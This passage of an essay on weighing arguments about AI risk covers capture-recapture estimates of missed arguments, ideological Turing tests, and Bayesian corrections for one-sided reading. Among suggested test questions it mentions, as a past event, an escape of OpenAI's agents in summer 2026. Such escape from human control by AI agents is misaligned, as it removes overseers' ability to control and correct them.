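Suppose Ruth's fifteen pieces contain 24 distinct arguments. A friend who has never seen her list makes his own search and finds 18, including 12 of hers. He found half of the arguments that Ruth found, so he probably found about half of all the arguments there are. If 18 is half, the total is 36:

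24 × 18 / 12 = 36

Together they have seen 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 arguments, so about six remain unseen.

Medical researchers have used this method in systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, searched the journal *Diabetic Medicine* twice for clinical trials, once through the Medline database and once by hand. They estimated that there were 160 trials and that the two searches together had missed only two. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* applies the method to a surgical review that had found 40 articles, and estimates that the review missed three.

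The simple formula is biased when the numbers are small, so Spoor and colleagues recommend a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman. If the first search finds *M* items, the second finds *n*, and *m* are in both, the estimated total *N* and its variance are:

*N* = (*M* + 1)(*n* + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1

Var(*N*) = (*M* + 1)(*n* + 1)(*M* − *m*)(*n* − *m*)/((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2))

For Ruth and her friend, *N* is 35.5 with a variance of about 14.5, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 28 to 43. They have already seen 30 arguments, so they could have missed between 0 and about 13.

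Even that range is too narrow if the two searches aren't independent. Suppose Ruth's friend found four of the shared arguments in a post whose author had copied them from something on Ruth's list. Those four don't show how thorough his search was. Without them, he found 14 arguments, eight of which Ruth also found, and the estimate rises to 42. Ruth can spot such copies if she and her friend both log each author's source.

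Fame has the same effect even when nobody copies anyone. Suppose there are 60 arguments, 30 famous and 30 obscure. Ruth finds 21 of the famous ones and three of the obscure ones. Her friend finds 17 famous ones and one obscure one. Ruth found 70% of the famous arguments and 10% of the obscure ones, so she can expect to have found about 12 of her friend's 18. These are the numbers in the original example, so the formula again gives a total of 36. That implies six unseen arguments, but there are 30. Ruth should therefore treat the estimate as closer to a minimum.

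Two searches aren't enough to show whether they depend on each other, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources. In French hospitals, the doctors who record a diagnosis in the main database are often also responsible for reporting it elsewhere, so a case in one source is more likely to appear in another.

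Ruth could ask Owen to do a third search. Suppose he finds 20 arguments, 12 that Ruth had found and eight that she had missed. If her friend had found eight of the 12 that Ruth found but only one of the eight she missed, the friend's search and Ruth's probably overlap for some reason other than chance. They may have used the same sources, for example, or some arguments may be better known than others.

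The estimate can also be too high. If Ruth searches only for reasons to worry and her friend searches only for reasons not to, their lists will share very few arguments. With two shared arguments, the formula would give 216. Both searches have to look for the same kinds of arguments, or Ruth has to make a separate estimate for each position. She and her friend also need to agree on when two arguments are the same. If they decided that three of their 12 matches were different arguments, the estimate would rise from 36 to 48.

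Some reviewers use such estimates to decide when to stop looking, an approach tested in *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule*. But a count gives every item equal weight. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) points out that a few large, high-quality studies often dominate the evidence, so a reviewer can sometimes reach a clear answer without finding everything. Conversely, Ruth might have seen 30 out of 36 arguments about AI risk and still be missing the one that would change her mind most. Or the other six might be minor variations on arguments she already knows.

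### How long it takes and who can skip it

These times are rough guesses for one person covering five positions.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Keeping a log for four weeks, ten entries a week | 40 minutes |
| Asking people for recommendations and building the lists | 3 hours |
| Reading fifteen pieces at 45 minutes each | 11 hours |
| Making a second search and matching the arguments | 5 hours |

The total is about 20 hours, a quarter of what the median sceptic spent on the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project.

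Most people can skip capture and recapture. It is most useful to people who compile a syllabus or write a survey of the debate, because others will rely on their claim to have covered the arguments. Someone who reads only to form an opinion can assume that some arguments are missing without estimating how many.

A person who comes across AI risk only a few times a year can skip the log too, since it would have hardly any entries. Reading just the recommended piece for each position would take them about four hours, plus the time spent asking for recommendations. Ruth, who reads about AI risk every day, has more reason to keep a log, but a month is probably enough to reveal her main sources. She could keep another after changing jobs or joining a new group.

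Anyone who would make the same decisions at a p(doom) of 1% as at 25% can reasonably skip all of this. That may be true of Owen while he is finishing his degree, but it would change if he had to choose between a job building more capable models and one testing them for dangerous behaviour.

People who distrust the other side should still ask its members for recommendations, even if they drop the random picks, because this puts them in touch with someone who holds the view and can answer questions about it. If Owen asks one of Ruth's friends what to read and then writes back with his objections, he may learn which premise he had misunderstood, which he might not discover by reading alone.

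## How an ideological Turing test checks understanding of the other side

After reading three pieces for each of five positions, Ruth may feel that she understands the sceptics. To check, she could answer some questions as a sceptic would and see whether real sceptics can tell that she isn't one. This is an *ideological Turing test*, in which a person argues for a view they reject and judges try to tell them apart from people who hold it. The name comes from Alan Turing's test for machines, in which a judge talks to a computer and a human and tries to work out which is which.

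### Caplan's challenge to Paul Krugman

The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in a blog post for Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had said in an interview that liberals could explain what conservatives think but conservatives couldn't do the same for liberals. To check this, Caplan would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same with five libertarians and libertarian readers. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

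Someone who has met only weak versions of a view should fail this test, because judges who hold the view can ask about whatever those versions leave out. Owen could repeat a prediction of doom from a screenshot. But if a judge who worries about AI risk asked him why developers couldn't simply train a dangerous goal out of a system, he would have to make up an answer.

Caplan thought a fair comparison should match people in the same field. He expected libertarian academics to do well because they had to learn the standard liberal arguments to earn their degrees, while liberals could graduate without learning the libertarian ones. One commenter suggested that any minority has this advantage. If so, a student who fears catastrophe and works in Owen's department should be better at imitating Owen than he is at imitating her.

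The law professor Ilya Somin, another libertarian, soon tried writing as a liberal on his blog, and most respondents found the attempt unconvincing. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he pointed out that his readers already knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard. He also thought his rhetoric had not been aggressive enough. Neither problem shows that he misunderstood liberal arguments.

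### Atheists writing as Christians

The blogger Leah Libresco recalls in *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* that Krugman didn't take up the challenge. Libresco adapted the test for religion. The Volokh Conspiracy described her first trial, in which fifteen people, some atheists and the others Christians, each answered four questions as an atheist and four as a Christian. Readers then voted on which answers were sincere.

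Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* (2012) gives the votes of 93 Christian and 85 atheist judges on the Christian answers. The table averages these votes, leaving out one participant who identified as both.

| Writers | Christian judges convinced | Atheist judges convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Christians | 59% | 53% |
| Six atheists | 49% | 55% |

Christian judges found the real Christians somewhat more convincing, while atheist judges slightly preferred the imitations. One atheist convinced 48% of the atheists but only 23% of the Christians. Libresco therefore counts only judges from the imitated group when she names winners (*Returning to Turing Test Methodology*, Patheos, 2012). If Ruth asked her friends on the forum to judge her impression of a sceptic, they would compare it with the picture of sceptics they share with her.

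Individual results varied widely around the averages. Libresco, then an atheist, convinced 78% of the Christian judges, a larger share than any real Christian did. One real Christian convinced only 30%. The next year, according to Patheos, real Christians took the top three places, convincing 85% to 88% of Christian judges.

Judges sometimes relied on poor clues. One Catholic did well posing as an atheist because many atheist judges assumed no Christian would enjoy a particular webcomic. Caplan, who voted in the trial, wrote for Econlib (2011) that he took references to obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist, and long discussions of why God allows evil as a sign of a fake one. A Christian who knew these clues could have used them without understanding atheism any better.

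Libresco also found that her first questions for atheists were too easy to answer by guesswork. When she asked stranger questions the following year, the answers varied more, and some of the real atheists accused each other of being fakes.

A commenter on her article noticed that if real Christians write what a typical Christian would say, imitators only have to match the stereotype. Real Christians might do this because honest answers can do badly. A liberal Christian had complained that hers did, because people associated liberalism with atheism. Sincere answers may also be mistaken for fakes in other debates. In a test about social justice, described in Amptoons' *Intellectual Turing Test Results*, a supporter of the movement convinced 75% of readers that he opposed it, while his sincere entry tied for the one readers thought most likely to be fake. He suspected he had written the sincere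 entry too quickly and too briefly.

### What larger studies found

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned the idea into a repeatable measure. They recruited 600 people in Britain from both sides of three disputes: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that someone on the other side might. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with the reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated each reason.

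A reason passed the absolute standard if people who really held the view agreed or strongly agreed with it. It passed the relative standard if it scored at least as high as the average for reasons given by people who really held the view, with that average rounded to the nearest point on the scale.

| Writers | Writing as | Passed absolute standard | Passed relative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 32% | 71% |
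| Non-vegans | Vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 49% | 54% |
| Leave voters | Remain voters | 46% | 64% |
| Remain voters | Leave voters | 44% | 66% |

The vegans' two scores differ so much because non-vegans rated even their own side's reasons only 4.49 on average. That rounds to 4, "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan's imitation could pass the relative standard without anyone agreeing with it. That standard is still the fairer one, since an imitator shouldn't have to be more persuasive than the people they imitate.

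Brand and colleagues conclude that opponents understood each other well. But they tested whether people could list acceptable reasons, which is easier than defending a view under questioning. They also removed sarcastic and insulting remarks before showing the reasons to raters, and those remarks might have exposed some imitators.

People who passed thought better of their opponents than those who failed, though usually not by much. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that the other side was ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed under the absolute standard rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative standard, the figures were 58% and 56%. The gap may be larger under the absolute standard partly because non-vegans passed it far more often.

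People who spent more time researching the subject, or discussing it with opponents, did no better, though Brand and colleagues had expected them to. On vaccines, people who reported more discussion with opponents did slightly worse, if anything. The researchers asked only how often people did these things, so someone who read their own side's articles every day would have counted as well informed. Ruth's twenty hours of sampling and reading therefore don't guarantee that she could pass.

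Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a study closer to Caplan's idea. Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols asked 902 American partisans to write at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers assigned each writer's party at random, so about half had to pretend. Another 746 people, offered a bonus for correct answers, did no better than chance at identifying the fakes, even with statements from their own party. Strong partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did, and having friends in the other party made little difference.

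These results count against the assumption that people who have seen only weak versions of a view will fail the test. Knowing a weak version may be enough to pass at 100 words. Most Americans can name the main positions of both parties, and the judges couldn't ask follow-up questions. But Mastroianni and colleagues also mention research by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare. Imitating the other side may be harder on AI risk, since many of the machine learning experts Field surveyed didn't know basic ideas from AI safety.

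There was also no correlation between how many readers the writers expected to fool and how many they fooled, so Ruth can't rely on her own sense that her imitation of a sceptic is convincing.

The researchers also tried computers as judges. A statistical model got about 70% of the statements right, so the fakes differed from the real ones in ways that people had missed. GPT-4 mistook fakes for real statements more often than the human readers did. That was in May 2024, and today's models might do better but could have other weaknesses as judges. According to *Framing the Narrative* (2026), replacing one side's political terms with the other's reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed ones. A chatbot's verdict on Ruth's answers might likewise depend on whether she wrote "doomers" or "safety researchers".

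Taking the test may change people. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people argue for their own side or the opposite side, either in writing or in a debate. Arguing the opposite side shifted people's positions and reduced their hostility, though the reduction lasted among the debaters and faded among the writers. Ruth should write down her p(doom) before the test so she can see whether it moves and, if it does, ask whether she learned anything that justifies the change.

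### Attempts on AI risk

In 2024 Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, debated the economist Robin Hanson. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira puts his own p(doom) at around 50% and Hanson's below 1%. To prepare, he read nearly everything Hanson had written on the subject and argued Hanson's case himself in what he called an ideological Turing test. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he admits this "wasn't quite enough" to anticipate Hanson's answers.

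Shapira describes no blind judges, so his exercise was more preparation for a debate than a test. The debate did let him check his understanding another way, by comparing the answers he expected with the ones Hanson gave. He found that each of Hanson's claims rested on many others. Hanson measures AI progress by how many jobs it takes over and thinks human-level AI could be a century away, while Shapira looks at how many kinds of problem AI can solve and how well. Knowing Hanson's conclusion, or even his main argument, wouldn't have been enough to predict how he would answer an objection.

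Someone preparing to imitate one person must learn that person's peculiarities, and Hanson has many. Shapira could therefore have failed to predict Hanson and still passed as a typical sceptic, or the reverse.

Sceptics have tried this too. In Internet of Bugs' *AI Doomer Doublethink*, a critic of the case for catastrophe gives his "best version of the Doomer argument", but first warns readers that it contains huge, unwarranted assumptions, so they know from the start that he doesn't believe it. People who do believe the argument would have to judge whether he got it right.

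### A protocol for AI risk

A blind test needs people from both camps, but not very many. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 for its eight-week project, and a test would take each judge less than an hour. Ruth and Owen could organise one as follows:

1. Choose a specific position. Ruth writes as someone who expects society to absorb AI at its own pace, and Owen as someone who expects people to lose control of it.
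2. Ask at least four people who really hold each position to answer the same questions in the same number of words. If possible, collect their answers before telling them about the test, so that they don't write to a stereotype, and then ask permission to use them.
3. Have an editor correct the spelling and remove personal stories, since a claim to have worked at an AI company could convince judges by itself.
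4. Recruit 20 judges who hold the position and haven't seen any of the answers. Show each judge the imitator's answers beside those of one real holder, in random order, using each real holder equally often.
5. Ask each judge which set is the imitation, how sure they are, and which sentence gave it away.
6. Repeat the test with an imitator who has read almost nothing about the position. If the judges can't spot that person, the questions are too easy.

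The choice of position matters because sceptics disagree with one another. If Ruth wrote as an advocate of *AI as Normal Technology* and the judges shared Bender's views, they might reject an excellent imitation.

Libresco's experience suggests asking questions that people can't answer from a slogan. These would work for both positions:

- Which popular argument on your own side do you find weak?
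- What could happen by 2030 that would make you change your mind?
- Did the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 change your estimate of the risk, and why?
- What do your critics most often misunderstand?
- What should governments do about AI next year?

An organiser with more time could let each judge send both writers a follow-up question. This would bring the test closer to Caplan's hour of questioning and make it harder to pass with a few memorised arguments.

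If the imitation is perfect, each of the 20 judges has a 50% chance of picking it out. The probability that at least 14 judges choose correctly is then 5.8%, and the probability that at least 15 do is 2.1%. The test therefore needs at least 15 correct choices to detect an imitator at the usual 5% significance level.

If the judges make fewer than 15 correct choices, the imitator hasn't necessarily passed. The table shows how often the test would detect imitators of different quality. With 100 judges, the threshold is 59 correct choices.

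| Chance that each judge is right | Caught by 20 judges | Caught by 100 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (perfect imitation) | 2% | 4% |
| 60% | 13% | 62% |
| 70% | 42% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | Almost 100% |

An imitator whom 70% of judges could identify would pass a test with 20 judges more often than not. A test that small is good at catching bad imitations, but passing it doesn't prove that an imitation is good. Having 20 people judge five pairs each wouldn't be as good as having 100 judges, because a judge who relies on a misleading clue will probably rely on it every time.

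The judges' comments may be more useful to Ruth than the score. If several judges mark her claim that hospitals will adopt AI slowly because doctors are stubborn, she can find the reasons given by people who actually hold the position.

As a quicker test, Ruth could write a page defending the position and show it to one person who holds it. Brand and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's advice to restate an opponent's position so well that the opponent says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." One polite reader's approval is much weaker evidence than the verdicts of 20 blind judges, but that reader could still point out a missing premise.

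### What a pass leaves open

A writer can pass or fail the test because of vocabulary rather than understanding. Owen could learn in an afternoon to write "instrumental convergence" where a member of Ruth's forum would, without being able to say why the idea might be true. Someone who understands the argument but calls it "wanting to stay switched on" might sound like an outsider. One reader of Shapira's debate thought that Hanson, who compared superintelligence to corporations, wasn't using "superintelligence" the way people worried about AI do. We can't tell from his wording whether he misunderstood them or understood the distinction and rejected it.

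Chatbots now make it possible to cheat on the test. Mastroianni and colleagues collected their statements in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Today Owen could paste the five questions into a chatbot and submit its answers. If he passed, the judges would learn nothing about how well he understands the other side. Organisers could have people write under supervision or answer aloud, though a spoken test would make it harder to hide who is speaking. People testing only themselves have no reason to cheat, but they still need to write without a chatbot.

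Caplan also argued that a position is less likely to be right if someone can explain it correctly and still disagrees with it, though he admitted that this was an imperfect guide. But if Ruth and Owen both pass the test, his rule would count against both of their views and favor neither. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants were in a similar situation, since each group could list the other's best arguments and they still disagreed.

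A person can also pass with large gaps in their reading. Judges look for the arguments that people on their side usually give, and Brand and colleagues deliberately asked for reasons that opponents would offer, whether or not they were good ones. If Ruth gives two arguments in each of her five answers, she can pass knowing only ten of the twenty arguments for a lower risk, and the ten she doesn't know may include the strongest.

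## How far to adjust a probability for arguments never seen

Even if Ruth kept a log, read fifteen pieces and passed an ideological Turing test, she would still never see some arguments. If she knows that her filters favour the concerned side, she can predict which side most of the missing arguments would support. That suggests she could correct her p(doom) by calculating how much her reading would have moved her without the filters.

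### The correction step by step

Suppose the risk from AI is either high, because AI is on course to cause a catastrophe, or low, because it isn't. Before seeing the evidence, Ruth assigns a 10% probability to the risk being high. This is her *prior*. She then comes across ten arguments, nine for high risk and one against.

People come up with plausible arguments even for things that are false. Suppose 60% of all arguments favour high risk if the risk is high, and 40% do if it is low. If Ruth takes her ten arguments at face value, she can calculate her new probability like this:

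1. Convert the prior into odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111.
2. Find each argument's likelihood ratio. An argument for high risk is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable if the risk is high. An argument against is 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 times as probable.
3. Combine the ten arguments: 1.5⁹ × 0.667 = 25.6.
4. Multiply the prior odds by the result, 0.111 × 25.6 = 2.85, and convert back into a probability: 2.85/3.85 = 74%.

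Now suppose that each argument for high risk has a 0.9 probability of reaching her, and each argument against has a 0.1 probability. If the risk is high, 100 arguments would include 60 for and 40 against, of which 54 and 4 would reach her, so 54/58, or 93.1%, of the arguments she met would be for high risk. If the risk is low, 100 arguments would include 40 for and 60 against, of which 36 and 6 would reach her, and the share would be 36/42, or 85.7%. She would meet mostly arguments for high risk in either case, so each one is weak evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.931/0.857 = 1.086, and the ratio for an argument against is 0.069/0.143 = 0.483. Together, the nine arguments for and one against multiply her odds by 1.086⁹ × 0.483, or about 1.02, so her probability stays at about 10%.

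The table adds a weaker filter, which lets arguments against high risk through one third as often.

| | No filter | One third as often | One ninth as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share for high risk, if risk is high | 60% | 81.8% | 93.1% |
| Share for high risk, if risk is low | 40% | 66.7% | 85.7% |
| Likelihood ratio, argument for | 1.5 | 1.227 | 1.086 |
| Likelihood ratio, argument against | 0.667 | 0.545 | 0.483 |
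| All ten arguments together | 25.6 | 3.45 | 1.02 |
| New odds | 2.85 | 0.383 | 0.113 |
| New probability | 74% | 28% | 10% |

The filter makes each of the nine arguments for high risk weaker evidence, so Ruth needs to reduce their weight. If arguments against high risk get through a third as often, she might instead count the one she met as three and leave the nine at full weight. She would then have nine for and three against, which multiplies her odds by 1.5⁶ = 11.4 and gives 56%, twice the correct figure.

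### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats the arguments as independent. If Ruth's nine are three arguments in different words, her odds are multiplied by only 1.5³ × 0.667 = 2.25, and the face-value answer drops from 74% to 20% before she corrects for any filter. The 2025 count of experts' conclusions about existential risk found 19 more pessimistic conclusions than optimistic ones. Treated as independent arguments, those 19 would multiply anyone's odds by more than 2,000, which is absurd. The formula is useful for seeing how much a filter can matter, but not for combining all the arguments in a literature.

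It also gives every argument the same strength, and the 60% and 40% are invented. With 55% and 45%, the face-value answer would be 36%, and with 70% and 30% it would be 99%.

Finally, it ignores how many arguments Ruth met. Under the one-ninth filter, about 1.4 times as many arguments would reach her if the risk were high as if it were low, so the total would be evidence about the risk for someone who knew how many to expect. Ruth doesn't know that, and ten could be many or few depending mostly on how much time she spent reading.

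### The same correction for a sceptical diet

Owen also starts at 10%, but he sees one argument for high risk and nine against. Taken at face value, these arguments multiply his odds by 1.5 × 0.667⁹ = 0.039, which leaves him at 0.4%. If arguments for high risk reach him one third as often as arguments against, he should be at 3.1%. If they reach him one ninth as often, he should be at 9.9%.

| How often the disfavoured side's arguments get through, relative to the other side's | Ruth | Owen |
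|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 74% | 0.4% |
| One half | 43% | 1.6% |
| One third | 28% | 3.1% |
| One ninth | 10% | 9.9% |
| One twentieth | 7% | 14% |

Owen's and Ruth's corrections are the same size in terms of odds, although his estimate rises by less than three percentage points, from 0.4% to 3.1%, while hers falls by 46. Owen may think he has less to correct, but his estimate has become more than seven times as large, which would matter to anyone deciding whether to spend money on preventing a catastrophe.

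In the last row, Ruth's probability is below her prior and Owen's is above his. With a filter that strong, Ruth would expect to see almost no arguments against high risk, so the one she saw counts for more than the nine in favor of it.

### Reporting a range

Ruth has to guess the filter's strength, and the table shows that her guess can change the answer from 7% to 74%. Readers wouldn't see this if she gave only one corrected figure. She could instead say, "I get 10% if sceptical arguments reach me a ninth as often as the others, and 43% if they reach me half as often." Someone who thinks she has misjudged her filters can then replace her guess with their own.

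Suppose she also wants a single figure, and thought beforehand that no filter, a one-third filter and a one-ninth filter were equally likely. She should then weight the three answers, 74%, 28% and 10%, by how probable each filter makes her reading. Given her prior, she would see nine arguments to one about 0.5% of the time with no filter, 11% with the one-third filter and 36% with the one-ninth filter. Her lopsided reading is therefore evidence of a strong filter, and the weighted average is 15%. A simple average, which ignores this evidence, would be 37%.

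The same calculation gives Owen 7%. At face value, Ruth's estimate was about 170 times his. Once both admit that they don't know how strong their filters are, hers is a little more than twice his.

### Why fresh sampling works better

Ruth can avoid estimating a selection probability if she finds some of the missing arguments. Suppose she draws ten new ones at random from a list that covers both sides equally well, and six favour high risk. The ten together multiply her odds by 1.5⁶ × 0.667⁴ = 2.25. If she sets aside her old reading and uses only these ten, she gets 20%.

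She would learn more from the new arguments even if she knew exactly how strong her old filter was. On average, one argument from a fair list moves the log odds as far toward the truth as two and a half to three arguments that came through the one-ninth filter.

She can't use the fifteen pieces for this kind of count, because she decided beforehand how many to read from each of the five positions. They are useful because she can judge their arguments. Suppose one piece contains an argument that is five times as probable if the risk is low as if it is high. Reading it would lower her probability from 28% to 7%. She couldn't have learned of this argument from the formula, which treats the arguments she hasn't read as average.

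### What unread evidence should do to confidence

*Unpossessed evidence* is philosophers' term for evidence that a person knows or suspects exists but hasn't examined. In his 2019 book *Knowing Our Limits*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne imagines Sammy, who studied a dozen articles and a couple of books on free will in graduate school and concluded that it is compatible with determinism. Years later, in a library, she notices several dozen books on the question that she has never opened, some of which argue against her conclusion. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her position is common because controversial issues usually have a lot of evidence on both sides, and only serious experts are likely to have examined most of it.

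According to The Philosopher magazine's summary, Ballantyne advises people to become less confident unless they can identify a specific way the unread literature is biased. A study of nicotine addiction funded by a tobacco company would be an example. Ruth can't point to a bias like that in the sceptical literature as a whole, and neither can Owen in the case for worry.

Unread evidence isn't always a reason for doubt. Hardly anyone has read most of the research on smoking and lung disease, but people have no reason to think the rest would contradict what they know. They also don't need to read a book arguing that the earth is flat before rejecting the idea. AI risk is different because people with a reasonable chance of being right have studied the question and reached opposite conclusions. Ruth can't dismiss the sceptics' work by reasoning that the risk is high and so any argument against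 it must contain a mistake, because the same reasoning would protect any belief from any evidence.

Advice to "be less confident" is also ambiguous when the belief is a probability. Owen's p(doom) is 1%, so being less confident that AI is safe means raising it. Ruth's is 25%, so being less confident could mean moving toward her prior or toward 50%. The right adjustment depends on which way the unread arguments probably lean. If Owen has good reason to think most of them favour high risk, he should raise his estimate now. If he has no idea which way they lean, he should leave it where it is but expect it to change more as he reads.

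Ballantyne also worries that people's evidence is rarely a *fair sample*, which he defines as one drawn so that every possible sample of that size was equally likely. Ruth's reading clearly fails this test. But a fair sample isn't always the best thing to read. A random dozen articles from everything ever written about free will would be mostly mediocre, and Sammy would learn more from a dozen that specialists on opposing sides had recommended. Ruth needs a fair sample if she is going to count arguments, but judging them on their merits requires good ones from every side.

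Some philosophers support the case for doubt with thought experiments that Gilbert Harman published in 1973, in which evidence a person doesn't have seems to prevent them from knowing something. Goldberg objects in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* that the examples don't support so strong a conclusion. Harman thought they showed that such evidence can undermine knowledge, which is a weaker claim than saying it can make a belief unjustified. If Goldberg is right, Harman's examples don't show that Ruth's estimate is unreasonable merely because a journal she has never heard of contains good objections. But once she learns that her forum rarely links to sceptical work, she has that evidence and should use it.

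### When "I would have believed otherwise" is a reason for doubt

If Ruth had started a doctorate in Owen's department, she would probably put her p(doom) near 1%. Her course choice is an *irrelevant influence* on her estimate, meaning it affected what she believes but has no bearing on whether that belief is true.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later realised that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, between statements that are true by their meaning alone and statements that depend on how the world is. People who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though they knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because going to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction was sound.

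One response is that he was lucky. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin holds that someone with good reasons for a belief can just be glad that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) uses an invented experiment to show what is wrong with this. You watch a video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and find the data compelling. The experimenters then email to say that the video contained hidden cues for half the participants, and that everyone who saw the cues found the data compelling. They won't tell you which half you were in. It would be absurd to reply that pet therapy does work, so you must have been in the half that saw no cues.

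Vavova puts the chance that you saw the cues at about 50%. If some people who didn't see them remained unconvinced, the chance is higher for anyone who was convinced. Similarly, having read nine arguments for one side and only one for the other is evidence that your reading was filtered.

She proposes that people revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning reason that doesn't rest on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, yet their students had reached opposite conclusions about the distinction. One group had gone wrong, and it could easily have been his, so he had to become less confident. If he had known that Harvard's professors were so charismatic that students copied their opinions, while Oxford's were dull, he could have kept his view, because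 a professor's charisma has nothing to do with whether the distinction is sound.

Ruth should ask whether her course and forum were a better or worse place to learn about AI risk than Owen's department, leaving aside what each group concluded. She can count it against his colleagues that few of them have read anything on the subject, but not that they underestimate the danger. She must also count it against her own side that few of its members have trained a large model. If the two places come out about equal, she should move her probability some way toward Owen's, and he should move his some way toward hers. She has less reason to move if his colleagues have been joking about screenshots while her group has carefully studied both sides. But every objection in her own week of objections was followed by a reply, so it would be hard for her to defend the claim that her group did so.

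Roger White argues in *You just believe that because* that learning about such influences raises no new problem. He thinks Cohen should be bothered that intelligent people disagree with him, and that how Cohen came to his belief adds nothing. Vavova replies that people can have reason to doubt a belief that nobody disputes, for example if they discover that a dictator has brainwashed everyone. Ruth and Owen already disagree, so it hardly matters in their case whether White or Vavova is right. It would matter in a research group whose members had all learned from one reading list and agreed with one another, because the shared list would still be a reason for doubt.

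White also warns that if people had to prove their own reliability without relying on anything in doubt, they could believe almost nothing. Vavova's principle avoids this by requiring revision only when there is a positive reason to suspect a mistake, rather than the mere possibility of one.

Some philosophers think that two people can respond differently to the same evidence and both be rational. Among the Forecasting Research Institute's participants, the sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes and the concerned group from what humans did to other large animals. Even if both starting points are reasonable, it can matter that participants could have ended up with the other one, because Vavova argues that an influence can also lead people to break their own rules. Suppose Ruth normally distrusts long chains of theoretical reasoning but makes an exception for the one her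 friends accept. Her membership of the group is then a reason to check her estimate, even if people with other rules could reasonably share it.

Many cases are unclear. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (2023) describes a historian of medicine, the daughter of a prominent communist, who finds documents showing that the Soviet Union contained a plague outbreak. A friend who hasn't read them says her upbringing has biased her. Yarandi thinks this should worry her a little but doesn't require her to give up her belief. It does give her a reason to find out how biased she is or, if she can't, to look for more documents. She could also show the ones she has to people with a different upbringing and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Yarandi regards these steps as commendable but optional.

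Each has an equivalent for Ruth. She could log her exposure, sample new arguments, or lay out her case to someone who belongs to neither group. All three would give her information that she can't get by adjusting her probability. Yarandi writes mainly about whether to keep a belief and leaves open whether such a worry should also lower a person's confidence, so his argument doesn't rule out a modest correction in the meantime.

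### How people correct too much

A lopsided diet can also be accurate. Journalists call it *false balance* when coverage gives two sides equal weight although the evidence strongly favours one, as when a programme pairs a climate scientist with someone who denies that the planet is warming. If nothing filtered Ruth's reading, and she met nine arguments for high risk because the arguments really do favour that side, as they favour one side on evolution, then 74% was the right answer and correcting it to 10% throws away good evidence. She therefore needs evidence from outside her reading that it was filtered, such as a log of where the arguments came from.

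The filter may also hide some arguments that the danger is greater. A researcher who thinks she knows how to build a dangerous AI system has a good reason not to publish the details, even though they might be the best evidence that the danger is near. Companies may also have unpublished test results that would reassure people. But anyone can claim to have secret arguments, so the mere possibility that they exist shouldn't move Ruth's probability far in either direction.

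People can also correct for the same thing several times. Ruth might halve her estimate because her forum is one-sided, halve it again because doubters have left the field, and halve it a third time because her friends reinforce one another, which would take it from 24% to 3%. These reasons overlap, since each is partly that few sceptical arguments reach her, and she should adjust for that only once.

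The most common mistake is probably to discount only the arguments one dislikes. Suppose Ruth and Owen both start at 10% and meet the same ten arguments, five on each side. Ruth throws out three sceptical arguments because they come from people who work for AI companies. Owen throws out three from the other side because they come from people who have built careers on warning others. Ruth now has five arguments for the risk and two against, and her estimate rises to 27%. Owen has two for and five against, and his falls to 3%. Both may be right about the motives they found, but neither looked for motives on their own side.

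*When and why people think beliefs are debunked by scientific explanations* (2020) found experimental evidence of this kind of bias. When people judged whether an explanation debunked a religious, moral or scientific belief, their verdicts depended on whether it described the mind working normally or abnormally. But what they already believed could also bias those verdicts. Ruth could guard against this by writing down her rule before she applies it. A rule that disqualifies authors who work for AI companies, for example, would also disqualify Coxon's colleagues on Anthropic's safety staff, whose warnings Ruth finds persuasive.

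*The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay from the LessWrong forum, argues that finding out a source was unreliable is a good reason to doubt everything based on it, but not to reject it all. An unreliable source isn't wrong about everything. The essay also argues that technical arguments, where they exist, should take priority over speculation about people's motives. If Ruth can check whether a company's safety test works, she doesn't need to guess why the company published it.

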